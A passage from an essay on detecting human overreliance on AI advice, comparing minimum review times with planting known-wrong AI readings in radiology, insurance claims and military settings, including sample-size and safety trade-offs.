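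A minimum review time could still help by limiting how many decisions each reviewer can make. At ten seconds per claim, the Cigna medical director's 121,000 denials would have taken 336 hours, slightly more than all the eight-hour weekdays in those two months. Cigna would have had to use more doctors or deny fewer claims this way. That would have made rubber-stamping more expensive, even if the doctors checked no more carefully.

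Keeping the limit secret would make it harder to game, but only until the hospital first questions someone about their times. Reviewers may also face pressure to work quickly. ProPublica reports that Cigna's medical directors received a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. Critics cite these figures as evidence of neglect, but the company can use them to measure productivity, and a reviewer who wanted a good scorecard had little reason to slow down.

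### Planting wrong advice

An alternative to timing reviews is to insert cases in which the advice is known to be wrong and count how many the reviewer accepts, which measures overreliance directly. Airport security uses a similar method, in which software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener reports them. A physician who spends four seconds on each planted error and catches 19 of 20 is doing better than one who spends a minute on each and misses half.

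Reviewers can't pass such a test by waiting idly, but they could pass it by rejecting every reading, so the hospital also has to count how often they reject correct readings.

The main drawback of planting errors is that a precise estimate requires many cases. If a physician accepts four of 20 planted errors, the estimated rate is 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 44%. If the physician accepts 20 of 100, the range narrows to between 13% and 29%. A hospital that adds four test cases to a daily list of 200 films will need 25 working days to reach 100. Timing, by comparison, gives a figure for every acceptance with almost no extra work.

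Preparing the cases also takes expert time. If two radiologists each spent half an hour on each case, agreeing on the right answer and writing a believable wrong reading, 100 cases would take 100 hours. Reusing the AI's real past mistakes is faster and more realistic. But the hospital knows only about the mistakes that somebody eventually noticed, which are probably easier to catch than the rest, so physicians may do better on the test than in ordinary work.

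Planting errors also changes the work it is meant to measure, and the more accurate the AI is, the greater the change. If physicians read 200 films a day and the AI is wrong on 5% of them, four planted errors raise the daily total from ten to 14. If the AI is wrong on only one film in 1,000, physicians normally see one error every five days, but with four planted each day they would see 21. They might then start checking much more carefully, which would be good for patients but would lead the test to overstate how carefully they usually check.

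Finally, the wrong advice must never take effect. A hospital can have software cancel the planted reading as soon as the physician accepts it, although a fault in that software could harm a patient. An insurer could safely plant claims that its system had wrongly marked for denial and cancel the denial letters. If the insurer's doctors missed the errors because they could see only codes, the test would reveal a flaw in the process that more time or diligence would not fix. Planting false targets in a live military system would be far more dangerous, because failing to remove even one could kill someone. Military tests would have to take place in a separate exercise, where officers would know that no strike would follow and might behave differently.
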